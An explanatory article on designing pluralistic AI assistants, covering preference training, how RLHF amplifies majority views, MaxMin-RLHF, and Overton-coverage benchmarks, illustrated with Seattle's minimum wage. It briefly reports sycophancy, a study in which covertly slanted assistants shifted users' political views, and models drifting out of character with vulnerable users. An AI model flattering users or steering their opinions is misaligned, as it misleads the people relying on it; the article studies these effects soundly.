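# Designing pluralistic AI assistants that represent diverse users without fragmenting shared facts

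## What is a pluralistic assistant, and which facts must be shared?

A pluralistic assistant is an AI assistant designed to represent several legitimate perspectives. The idea belongs to pluralistic alignment, a branch of AI research that aims to make systems reflect the disagreements between people, which the usual training methods average out. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini every week, and that these products typically present everyone with the same friendly, helpful character. The people who use them differ in politics, religion and culture, but they also share cities, laws and elections, so a pluralistic assistant has to represent their different perspectives without giving them different facts.

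### From language model to assistant

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train it to continue books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a forum argument well requires some internal model of the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. A pretrained model can therefore write the next paragraph of a socialist's post or a libertarian's, and nothing in pretraining determines which of these voices users should hear.

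Post-training does that. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses, and then train it on human preferences. The classic recipe, which Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, trace back to 2017 experiments with simple robots and Atari games, starts with people who compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). In the usual formulation, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

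P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If two answers have equal scores, either is equally likely to be chosen, and if answer A leads by one point, it should win about 73% of the time. The assistant then answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, while Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces many of the human choices with those of a model applying written principles. In the basic version, the score depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the person choosing, so it tends towards an average where people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position*, a roadmap for the field, that this treats human variation as noise.

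The default assistant is the single character and set of answers a user gets when nobody has customised anything. It is one persona among many. A persona is a consistent voice with a stated role or viewpoint that a developer or user instructs the model to adopt. Consistency refers to values more than tone. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends but still has one persona.

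*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that a model returns to its default character but can also leave it. The researchers instructed three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity as they answered. The main direction of variation ran from theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant close to the consultants' end. When the researchers pushed the activity away from that end, the models took on other identities more readily. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default. This is encouraging for designers who want an assistant to speak from several viewpoints, but less so for those who want the rest of its behaviour to remain stable, since the same models also slid out of character unprompted, for instance in conversations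 with emotionally vulnerable users.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could be pluralistic. The question "Should our city raise its minimum wage?" can illustrate all three.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if its single response to a question x includes every reasonable answer and nothing else, or M(x) = W(x), where W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. Asked whether to raise the minimum wage, such a model might answer, "Some residents want a higher wage because full-time workers struggle with rent. Some would raise it but give small firms longer to adjust. Others would leave it alone because they expect fewer jobs and higher prices."

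Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked to. The notation adds a second input, an attribute a, such as a value, school of thought or culture, and the answer M(x, a) must be consistent with a. If the user asks for the view of someone who cares most about the survival of small firms, the model might answer, "Given that priority, the city should hold off, or phase in any rise slowly for firms with few staff." Someone has to decide which attributes to offer, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad ones risk stereotyping the people they represent.

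Distributional pluralism is a property of many answers taken together. A model has it, relative to a population G, if it gives each answer about as often as people in G would:

P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x)

Suppose that 50% of residents want a rise, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. The model should then favor a rise in about 500 of a thousand separate conversations. But a user who is told "Yes, raise it" learns nothing about the other half of the city, so the definition suits researchers who want to simulate a survey much better than it suits a resident with a question. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that the model will often give a common opinion even if it is harmful.

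Each definition also leaves open whose views count. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a claim to pluralism means little until it names a reference group. In their hypothetical example, two groups are equally large, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures still gives the correct 50–50 split for the whole population, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. In the same way, an assistant could pass a test of citywide opinion while attributing landlords' opinions to tenants.

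One existing method runs a separate model for each community and weights the outputs by population share, such as the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), this method assumes that each community model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test.

### Settled facts, contested claims and value judgements

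All three definitions are about answers, and an answer usually mixes facts with opinions. Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer can be conclusively verified, or the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Read literally, the second definition lets a claim into the window on popularity alone, even if the evidence contradicts it. The definition allows extra restrictions imposed from above, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window can produce false balance, but it seems cleaner to sort claims by what could settle them.

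A settled fact is a claim that the evidence puts beyond reasonable dispute. A contested empirical claim is also about how the world is, but competent researchers still disagree on it. A value judgement is a claim about what is good, fair or important, and evidence alone cannot settle it.

The minimum-wage question contains all of these. In Seattle, for example, employers must pay $21.30 an hour from 1 January 2026, up from $20.76, and a city ordinance requires an increase every year in line with local inflation, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seattle's 2026 Minimum Wage* (2025). Both points are settled. Since the minimum wage will rise anyway, the question for residents is whether it should rise faster than prices.

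The effect of minimum wages on employment is contested. Dube and Lindner (2024), in *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*, describe it as the central issue in a controversy that goes back more than a century. In the textbook competitive market, a higher minimum wage reduces employment because employers replace some workers with machines and raise prices, which lowers sales. If employers have the power to hold wages down, a minimum wage can correct part of that distortion and need not reduce employment. Economists try to find out which account is right by estimating the own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% increase in wages caused by the policy.

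The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, whose author also co-wrote a review with Dube, puts the median estimate since 2010 at −0.04, meaning that a 10% gain in pay comes with only 0.4% fewer jobs. The institute favours higher minimum wages, but the estimates it summarises come from published studies.

The discussion paper *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, 2026) reexamines one of the best-known null results, a 2019 study of 138 minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016. The 2019 study divided the number of jobs by each state's current population. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez found that population tended to fall after minimum wages rose, so this ratio can hold steady while jobs disappear. When they used a fixed population figure instead, the same design showed significant job losses. They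 found even larger losses in restaurants.

Economists disagree even about what the existing research shows, which Neumark and Shirley (2021) call puzzling in *Myth or Measurement*. Their survey covers the US literature from the early 1990s to 2021. According to UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026), it found, contrary to the institute, that most of the research shows a higher minimum wage lowers employment, especially among younger and less-educated workers. Part of this gap probably comes from how studies are classified. The institute labels every elasticity between 0 and −0.4 "small negative" and counts it towards "little or no job loss", while a tally by direction would count the same estimate as a job loss. An assistant that repeats either headline as the state of the science is misleading its user. It can state as fact that economists disagree, roughly how far apart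 their estimates are, and what the disagreement depends on.

Suppose economists settled on an elasticity of −0.5. A policy that raised low pay by 10% would then eliminate about 5% of low-paid jobs, and total pay for low-paid workers would still rise by about 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). Most of these workers would be better off, but some would lose their jobs, and some small firms would cut their hours or close. How much weight the gains of low-paid workers deserve against the losses of small firms is a value judgement that better estimates cannot settle.

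### What may differ between two users

Suppose a dishwasher and a café owner in Seattle both ask the question, and each has told the assistant what matters most to them.

| Part of the answer | Dishwasher, who puts low pay first | Café owner, who puts small firms first | May it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | $21.30 an hour, rising yearly with inflation | The same | No |
| Effect on jobs | Disputed: estimates run from about zero to sizeable losses | The same range, with the same confidence | No |
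| Examples | Rent, shifts, take-home pay | Payroll, prices, opening hours | Yes |
| Conclusion | On your priorities, a faster rise looks worthwhile | On your priorities, a faster rise looks risky | Yes, if the answer names the priority it rests on |

The top two rows describe factual invariance, meaning that the assistant makes the same factual claims whoever is asking and whatever persona it uses. The first row is easy to check, but the second is harder because an assistant can violate it without saying anything false. If the dishwasher's answer mentions only the Economic Policy Institute's summary and the café owner's mentions only Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, every statement in both may be accurate, but the two users will still form different beliefs about the economy. So for contested claims, the assistant must also give every user the same range of estimates and express the same degree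 of confidence.

A workable standard for sharing facts between two users is that the assistant would give either user, if asked, any fact it gave the other, and that it leaves nothing out of either answer that would change the overall picture. Requiring identical wording or detail would be too strict, because a café owner may need to know about payroll rules that are of no use to a dishwasher.

Answers can go wrong here through sycophancy or false balance. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, such as telling the café owner that job losses are certain. Ziems and colleagues note that preference training can make it worse. False balance, which a clumsy attempt at pluralism can cause, is presenting a poorly supported claim as if it were as credible as a well supported one, such as setting a rumour that Seattle has abolished its minimum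 wage beside the official rate.

### Why some facts have to be common

Seattle can have only one minimum-wage ordinance, so the dishwasher and the café owner have to reach a decision together. Suppose a ballot measure proposes $25 an hour. A voter who knows that the present rate is $21.30 will see a rise of about 17%, while a voter whose assistant gave the rate as $15 will see a rise of 67%. The two would in effect be debating and voting on different measures. Voters also need shared facts to hold officials to account. If a council member promises that the measure will eliminate no restaurant jobs, voters can judge her afterwards only if her supporters and opponents accept the same count of those jobs.

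Two residents can agree on the current wage, the job count and the range of published estimates and still vote in opposite directions, because they weigh low pay and small firms differently. They can also disagree about what the estimates leave uncertain. A person who finds the monopsony argument convincing can reasonably expect fewer job losses than her neighbour does, as long as both know their predictions are uncertain.

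Little is known about how much assistants damage this common stock of facts. Ziems and colleagues worry that models steered to each user's values will create personalised echo chambers, but they say this concern is largely theoretical so far and ask for studies of how pluralistic methods affect people's opinions. They also worry that any pluralistic method sets limits on which views are acceptable, and that those limits can silence marginalised people. This risk is a reason to keep the compulsory shared part small, and it is also why people dispute so bitterly who should draw the line.

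### Four designs

Developers have roughly four ways to build a pluralistic assistant.

The simplest pluralistic assistant gives everybody the same balanced answer, which is an application of Overton pluralism. An early system, Modular Pluralism, collected the outputs of several community-specific models and used another model to merge them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to produce the combined answer on its own. Since all users get the same text, they also get the same factual claims, right or wrong. Overton pluralism is the least studied of the three kinds of pluralism in Wu and Bodhwani's survey. Of the 38 entries in their grid of objectives and reference groups, 4 concern Overton pluralism, 16 concern steerable pluralism and 18 concern distributional pluralism.

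A steerable model gives each user or group an answer from a chosen perspective. The user may choose the perspective explicitly, or the developer may infer it through personalisation, which adapts answers to a user's profile, stated preferences or past conversations. Because different users then read different texts, developers must test for factual invariance, meaning that the facts stay the same across those texts.

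In the third design, several personas answer at once, side by side on the screen. Ghosh and colleagues, who advocate this design, stress that one model typically produces all the voices and that the purpose is to show the user the disagreement. They distinguish it from multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task and the user may never see them disagree. The user of a multi-persona assistant sees the rival claims, but may have to work out alone which differences are about values and which are about facts.

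The last option is to give each community a separate arena, a discussion space or assistant that it keeps for itself. A church, trade union or language community would run its own assistant, and its members could get answers in their own terms without asking a distant company to add their view to a menu. But nobody could routinely compare the dishwasher's answer with the café owner's, and keeping the facts the same would require an agreement between organisations that may not trust each other.

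## How does one assistant come to override minority views?

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asks, so training can suppress minority views even if nobody dislikes them. Developers can recruit raters fairly and record every choice accurately, and still end up with an assistant that almost never gives the answer three in ten raters preferred.

### From 70% of raters to nearly every answer

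Suppose developers are training an assistant on the Seattle question. Answer A recommends raising the minimum wage faster, and answer B recommends keeping the present rule. Both get the facts right. Seventy percent of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, and each rater would make the same choice every time.

The formula that turns a gap in scores into a probability is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Training runs it backwards, looking for the gap d that reproduces the raters' choices:

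1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 0.7, so d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

This gap accurately reflects a 70–30 split between raters who prefer A and raters who prefer B. But the reward model would learn the same gap if every rater leaned towards A and picked B 30% of the time out of indecision.

Most of the damage happens in the next step, reinforcement learning. (The whole recipe is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) Developers push the assistant towards high scores but penalise it for moving away from the starting model, since a model that chases the score freely can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the usual objective as:

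maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the assistant in training, π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far the first one's answer probabilities have moved from the second's, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, which gives:

final odds of A to B = starting odds × e^(d/β) = starting odds × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

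If the starting model gave A and B equal odds, a weight of 1 makes the odds 7 to 3 in favor of A. A weight of 0.1 raises 7/3 to the tenth power, which makes A about 4,800 times as likely as B.

| Raters who prefer A | Answers giving A, β = 1 | Answers giving A, β = 0.5 | Answers giving A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

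The figure of 4,800 assumes perfect optimisation. Real training stops short of that, and an assistant can mention both views in one answer. Still, training favours the majority view, and even a 55–45 split becomes lopsided when the penalty weight is low.

Setting β to 1 would yield distributional pluralism in this example, but developers want the sharpening in other cases. If 70% of raters notice that an answer gets the current wage wrong and 30% miss it, developers don't want an assistant that gives the wrong wage in 30% of conversations. A single penalty weight treats raters who hold a different value the same as raters who overlooked a mistake.

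### What the pooled score adds up

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled preferences ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that can differ from majority rule when there are more than two answers. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare all pairs equally often.

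Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival 60% of the time, so its count, the average of its win rates, is 0.6. Y beats X only 40% of the time but beats Z every time, so its count is 0.7 and it wins, although most raters like X best. The rule favours the minority here only because Z is in the comparison. Without Z, X wins 60–40. Whoever picks the candidate answers therefore influences which one wins, probably without knowing it.

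Raters could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked Z above Y, Y's count would fall to 0.4 and X would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known for giving voters this incentive, and that raters have it too.

A more serious problem for minorities is that a person's choice between two answers doesn't show how much the difference matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, used mostly by people from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes 80% of users worse off by one point and the rest better off by 20 points. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points, so the chatbot should include it. But the reward model learns to favour leaving it out,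 because 80% of raters chose the answer without it.

Collecting more pairwise choices would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method using only pairwise choices can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Asking raters how strongly they feel would supply the missing information, but it would also give more influence to people with strong feelings, and the same researchers warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

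### Skewed text, narrow panels and majority votes

The starting odds in the formula come from the text the model learned from, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as mostly English-language, Western and from the internet. If that text made the starting model favour A by 4 to 1, even a penalty weight of 1 would produce odds of about 9 to 1, cutting B's share from 30% to 10%. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who compared four models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States and found a Western lean however they prompted the models. Testing a model's answers cannot by itself show whether such a lean came from the text or from later training.

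The 70% in the example is also a share of raters, and raters may not resemble users. Ghosh and colleagues cite González Barman and colleagues (2025) on the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Of these raters, 53% were Southeast Asian, 89% had been to university and 47% were between 25 and 34, so a narrow panel is not necessarily American. If 30% of users hold a view but only 10% of raters do, the reward model learns a gap of 2.2 instead of 0.85.

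For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and collected 8,011 of their conversations with 21 models, mostly about the participants' values or controversial subjects. They then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody, and varied who was in the group. When 100 white Americans chose, the average American in the sample looked better off than when a representative 100 did, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred the white group. But non-white participants were worse off with that group's choice.

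A representative panel helps people who would otherwise be left out, but it doesn't make one model suit everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model. All the participants spoke English and took part through an online crowdwork platform, so the true range of preferences is probably wider.

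Participants in the same survey rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness received average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with scores spread widely above and below that. People seem to agree much more on wanting accurate answers than on wanting an assistant that shares their values.

Before training, developers commonly keep only the majority's label when several people label the same item. This can erase minority views even if the panel is broad. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025), an overview of Google's research, reports that annotators who identified as Black agreed with the majority label significantly less often than others did. In a dataset of safety ratings, South Asian women were 53% less likely than White men to rate a conversation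 as safe. Developers who train on a dataset with only majority labels can't see these differences.

Recording only the majority vote increases the majority's advantage further. Suppose five raters see each pair of answers and the developer records only the winner. With a 70–30 split in favor of A, A wins about 84% of these votes. The learned gap then rises from 0.85 to 1.64, and at a penalty weight of 0.1 the final odds in favor of A rise from 4,800:1 to about 13 million:1.

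### How much narrower do answers become?

The most direct evidence comes from Sorensen and colleagues, who compared models before and after post-training in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. They gave both versions multiple-choice survey questions and measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from that of real respondents. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. After post-training, the distance between Gemma, a small open model from Google, and US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and its distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The American and Japanese respondents were only 0.26 apart, about half the distance between the post-trained model and the Americans.

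The LLaMA models changed in the same direction. GPT-3 hardly changed on the survey questions, but its distance from human answers on a personality questionnaire fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm, though, that one of their two GPT-3 versions was post-trained from the other. They also found a drop in entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over the options. Ghosh and colleagues put the drop at roughly 50%. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the reward model.

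Professional philosophers make a good test case because they disagree so much. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked language models to simulate the positions of 277 philosophers and found artificial consensus on questions where the real philosophers are divided. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared simulated physicists and philosophers of science with human ones on 30 statements. The simulated groups' average agreement was, on average, within 9% of the humans'. A developer who checked only those averages would miss that the humans varied more, with standard deviations that exceeded the machines' by an average of 14.7% for physicists and 12.2% for philosophers.

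Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching to another company's assistant gives users less variety than they might expect, because different models narrow in similar directions. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan, and studied more than 70 models. For a sample of 100 requests, they drew 50 responses from each model and scored their similarity by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

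Twenty-five people also judged each of many responses. Reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that people disagreed about, even where overall quality was comparable. So the scores these models produce for training seem least reliable in the cases that matter for pluralism.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) challenges the similarity figures because nobody measured how similar human responses to the same requests would be. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format whatever they say. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but a good part of the reported similarity probably comes from the request itself.

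In the original paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this with 750 new responses from 15 models and found the river in 80.5% and the weaver in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. They also found a long tail of rarer images such as a train, a glacier and a candle, much of it from five models that tended to list several metaphors. This looks more like one dominant answer with suppressed alternatives than a complete collapse, and Schaeffer and colleagues could increase the variety just by changing the prompt. If political and moral answers follow the same pattern, which neither team tested, then minority views are still in the model, but users have to know to ask for them.

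People who don't ask for other views may drift towards the one they are given. In the two experiments of *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed US political topics with a language model and then made decisions about them. Without telling the participants, the researchers had given the model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. Participants moved towards the position of the biased model they had talked to. Those who recognised the bias were no less affected, which casts doubt on the idea that a warning label would be enough. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect slightly. The experiments show what a deliberately biased assistant can do. An ordinary default assistant, whose political lean is a separate question, could have a much smaller effect.

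### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing what training maximises. They first prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when everyone shares one reward model. Under their assumptions, the loss is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of others. The bound therefore depends more on how unusual a group's preferences are than on how small the group is. Shrinking a group from 30% to 3% of the raters raises the bound by less than 40%, while doubling ε doubles it.

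Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, follows an egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. The rule tells a society to maximise the welfare of its worst-off member. Applied to groups of raters, the objective becomes:

maximise over π: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Training then goes like this:

1. The developer chooses a number of groups and creates one reward model for each.
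2. An algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments settle. It needs to know who made which choice but doesn't need anyone's race, religion or party.
3. The developer checks which group's reward model gives the current assistant the lowest average score.
4. A reinforcement learning step improves the assistant for that group only, with the usual penalty for leaving the starting model.
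5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat. Once the worst-off group has caught up, another group becomes the worst off and gets the next update.

Adding a compromise, C, to the Seattle example shows the difference. C is a faster rise that small firms can phase in over several years. The majority scores A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.6. The minority scores A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.6.

| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Mean score | Worst-off group's score |
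|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faster rise | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B: no change | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C: phased rise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The mean picks A and max-min picks C. Ordinary pooled training would also pick A, which beats both rivals among 70% of raters.

Max-min does not always produce a compromise, though. It maximises the lowest group's average reward over many conversations, so it can also alternate between answers. If the assistant gave A half the time and B half the time, each group would average 0.5. That is worse than C at 0.6, but if C had scored only 0.4, max-min would select choosing at random between A and B. Each resident would then get a one-sided answer, which is fair between groups but not much use to the person reading it.

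MaxMin-RLHF did well in the experiments, but the conditions were favorable. Chakraborty and colleagues first tested it on GPT-2, a small early model, using film reviews. In a simulated population, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the two groups had no real conflict.

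A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the choices of the group that would later be the minority with 70% accuracy. This fell to 49% when the majority was twice as large and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. Trained assistants were then compared with the untuned Tulu model. By the minority's standards, the assistant trained on the ten-to-one data won 45% of comparisons, and the one trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 60%. By the majority's standards, MaxMin-RLHF did no worse, winning 57.5% compared with 55% without it. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the minority's gain is large enough to take seriously.

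The sorting step was perfect after four rounds, which isn't surprising because the simulated raters came from exactly two groups and the algorithm was set to find two. Real residents of Seattle don't divide so neatly. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less compute, also reports that competing objectives make the training unstable and that training several reward models on top of the reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

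### Who counts as a group, and can a small one block everyone?

Max-min protects only the groups that the developer's chosen number allows it to find. Suppose the 30% minority is really two groups, small-business owners (25% of all raters), who give C a 0.7, and workers who fear for their jobs (5%), who give it 0.1. Their combined average is still 0.6, so C looks as good as before, and the people who dislike it most have disappeared into an average. This is the original problem on a smaller scale. Looking for more groups would reveal them, but each group would then have less data behind its reward model, and at the limit every rater is a group of one. (Some researchers do build reward models for individuals, in order to personalise answers.)

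There is also a problem with the scores themselves that I think deserves more attention than it gets.

A Bradley-Terry model learns only the differences between answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged, but that group would no longer look worst off. To identify the worst-off group, a developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which the raters' choices don't determine. Sorensen and colleagues raise the same doubt about comparing reported values between people.

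Max-min is often criticized for giving small groups a veto. In the table, C wins whether the minority is 30% of raters or 0.3%. At 0.3%, nearly everyone loses 0.4 points so that three people in a thousand can gain 0.6. A small group with extreme ratings can sway the result even further. Suppose 1% of raters give A, B and C a score of 0 and give 0.1 to some answer D that everyone else rates at 0.15. Max-min picks D, which almost nobody wants. Because each update goes to the lowest-scoring group, a group also has a reason to understate its satisfaction.

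Developers don't have to choose between the two extremes. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions with a dial, α, for how much inequality matters. For people with scores j₁ to jₙ, and any α other than 1, it is:

w = (average of j^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the mean, and as α grows it approaches the score of the worst-off person. At α = 0.5, answer A scores 0.7² = 0.49 in the Seattle example, so the compromise, C, scores higher at 0.6. If the minority were only 1%, A would score higher, at 0.99² ≈ 0.98. C scores higher than A once the minority exceeds about 22.5%. A moderate α accounts for both the size of a group and the size of its loss, which seems more defensible than either extreme, though choosing α is itself a value judgement.

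Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which avoids naming groups. It gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range is a sign that something unrecorded divides the raters. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained less of the variation in scores for the combined data (53%) than for the helpfulness data alone (89%) or the harmlessness data alone (77%), which clearly revealed the hidden division.

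They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range, a cautious rule similar to max-min. An ordinary reward model rated the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best cautious version did so on 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. However, the division in this dataset came from giving raters two different instructions, and the method has not yet been shown to detect a division between communities.

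None of these rules distinguishes values from facts. If 5% of raters insisted that Seattle had abolished its minimum wage, max-min would treat them as a badly served minority and push the assistant towards a vaguer answer about the current rate. Ordinary pooled training would ignore those raters, but it would adopt the error if 70% of raters shared it. Developers who want to protect minority views this way therefore have to check settled facts against evidence separately, and use the groups' scores only to choose among answers that get those facts right.

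## Can one answer represent several views fairly?

Pooled training and max-min training both produce an assistant that recommends either the majority's choice or a compromise. An Overton-pluralistic assistant sets out all the reasonable views and leaves the choice to the user. Developers can prompt a model for such an answer, merge the outputs of several models, or train one model to write it by default. It is harder to find out whether the people described in the answer would agree that it represents them.

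### Scoring an answer

Suppose a survey of Seattle residents finds four views on the minimum wage, and an assistant gives this answer:

"Many residents want a faster rise because full-time workers struggle with rent. Others would phase it in so that small firms can adjust. Some business owners oppose it because they don't want to pay their staff more."

To score an answer, a researcher asks the holders of each view how well it represents them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). A view counts as covered if its holders' average rating is at least 4. This rule comes from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), but the numbers below are invented.

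| View | Share of residents | Holders' average rating | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it faster, because of rents | 45% | 4.5 | Yes |
| Raise it, but phase it in for small firms | 25% | 4.1 | Yes |
| Keep the present rule, to protect jobs | 20% | 2.2 | No |
| Abolish the legal minimum and leave pay to bargaining | 10% | 1.3 | No |

Coverage is the fraction of views in the reference set that the answer covers, here 2/4 = 0.5. A weighted version adds the shares of residents who hold the covered views, which gives 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

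The answer mentions opponents of a faster rise but attributes a motive to them that most would reject. A program that checked only whether their position appears would probably still give the answer credit. If the last sentence said that some residents expect a faster rise to cost workers their jobs, the opponents' rating might pass 4, and coverage would rise to 0.75, or 0.90 when weighted. Leaving out the abolitionists lowers the unweighted score by 0.25 but the weighted score by only 0.10.

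Neither version penalises an answer for adding views that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to pair coverage with validity, a check that people support the listed views or regard them as defensible. They also point out that the reference set depends on who proposed the views and who judged them. Some researchers collect views from online arguments. *PerSpectra*, for example, has 3,810 arguments on 100 controversial topics, drawn from the debate site Kialo and from Reddit. This is cheaper than a survey, but nobody asks the people who made the arguments whether a model's answer represents them.

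### What people recognise as their own view

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built their benchmark, OvertonBench, from the responses of 1,208 people who together resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated the answers of eight models, and voted on statements written by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted similarly, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups' views differed but overlapped.

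The eight models covered 39% of the viewpoints on average, or 48% when weighted by group size. Each model's unweighted score was between 35% and 42%. The algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control, and seven of the models covered none of them. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two, including the most popular one, so it scored 33% unweighted and 66% weighted. Pooling the best answers from all eight models would raise average coverage to 69%.

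The results don't show that the models leave out 61% of what Americans think, because about 60 people answered each question and some groups were tiny. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for covering one of four viewpoints, although only one participant (1.7%) held that viewpoint. The threshold is also strict. A hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, and seven of the eight real models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group agree less about whether an answer represents them, so that the group's average rating rarely reaches 4.

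No model was best at everything. The model o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the 45 questions about family, religion and everyday values. DeepSeek V3's results were roughly the reverse.

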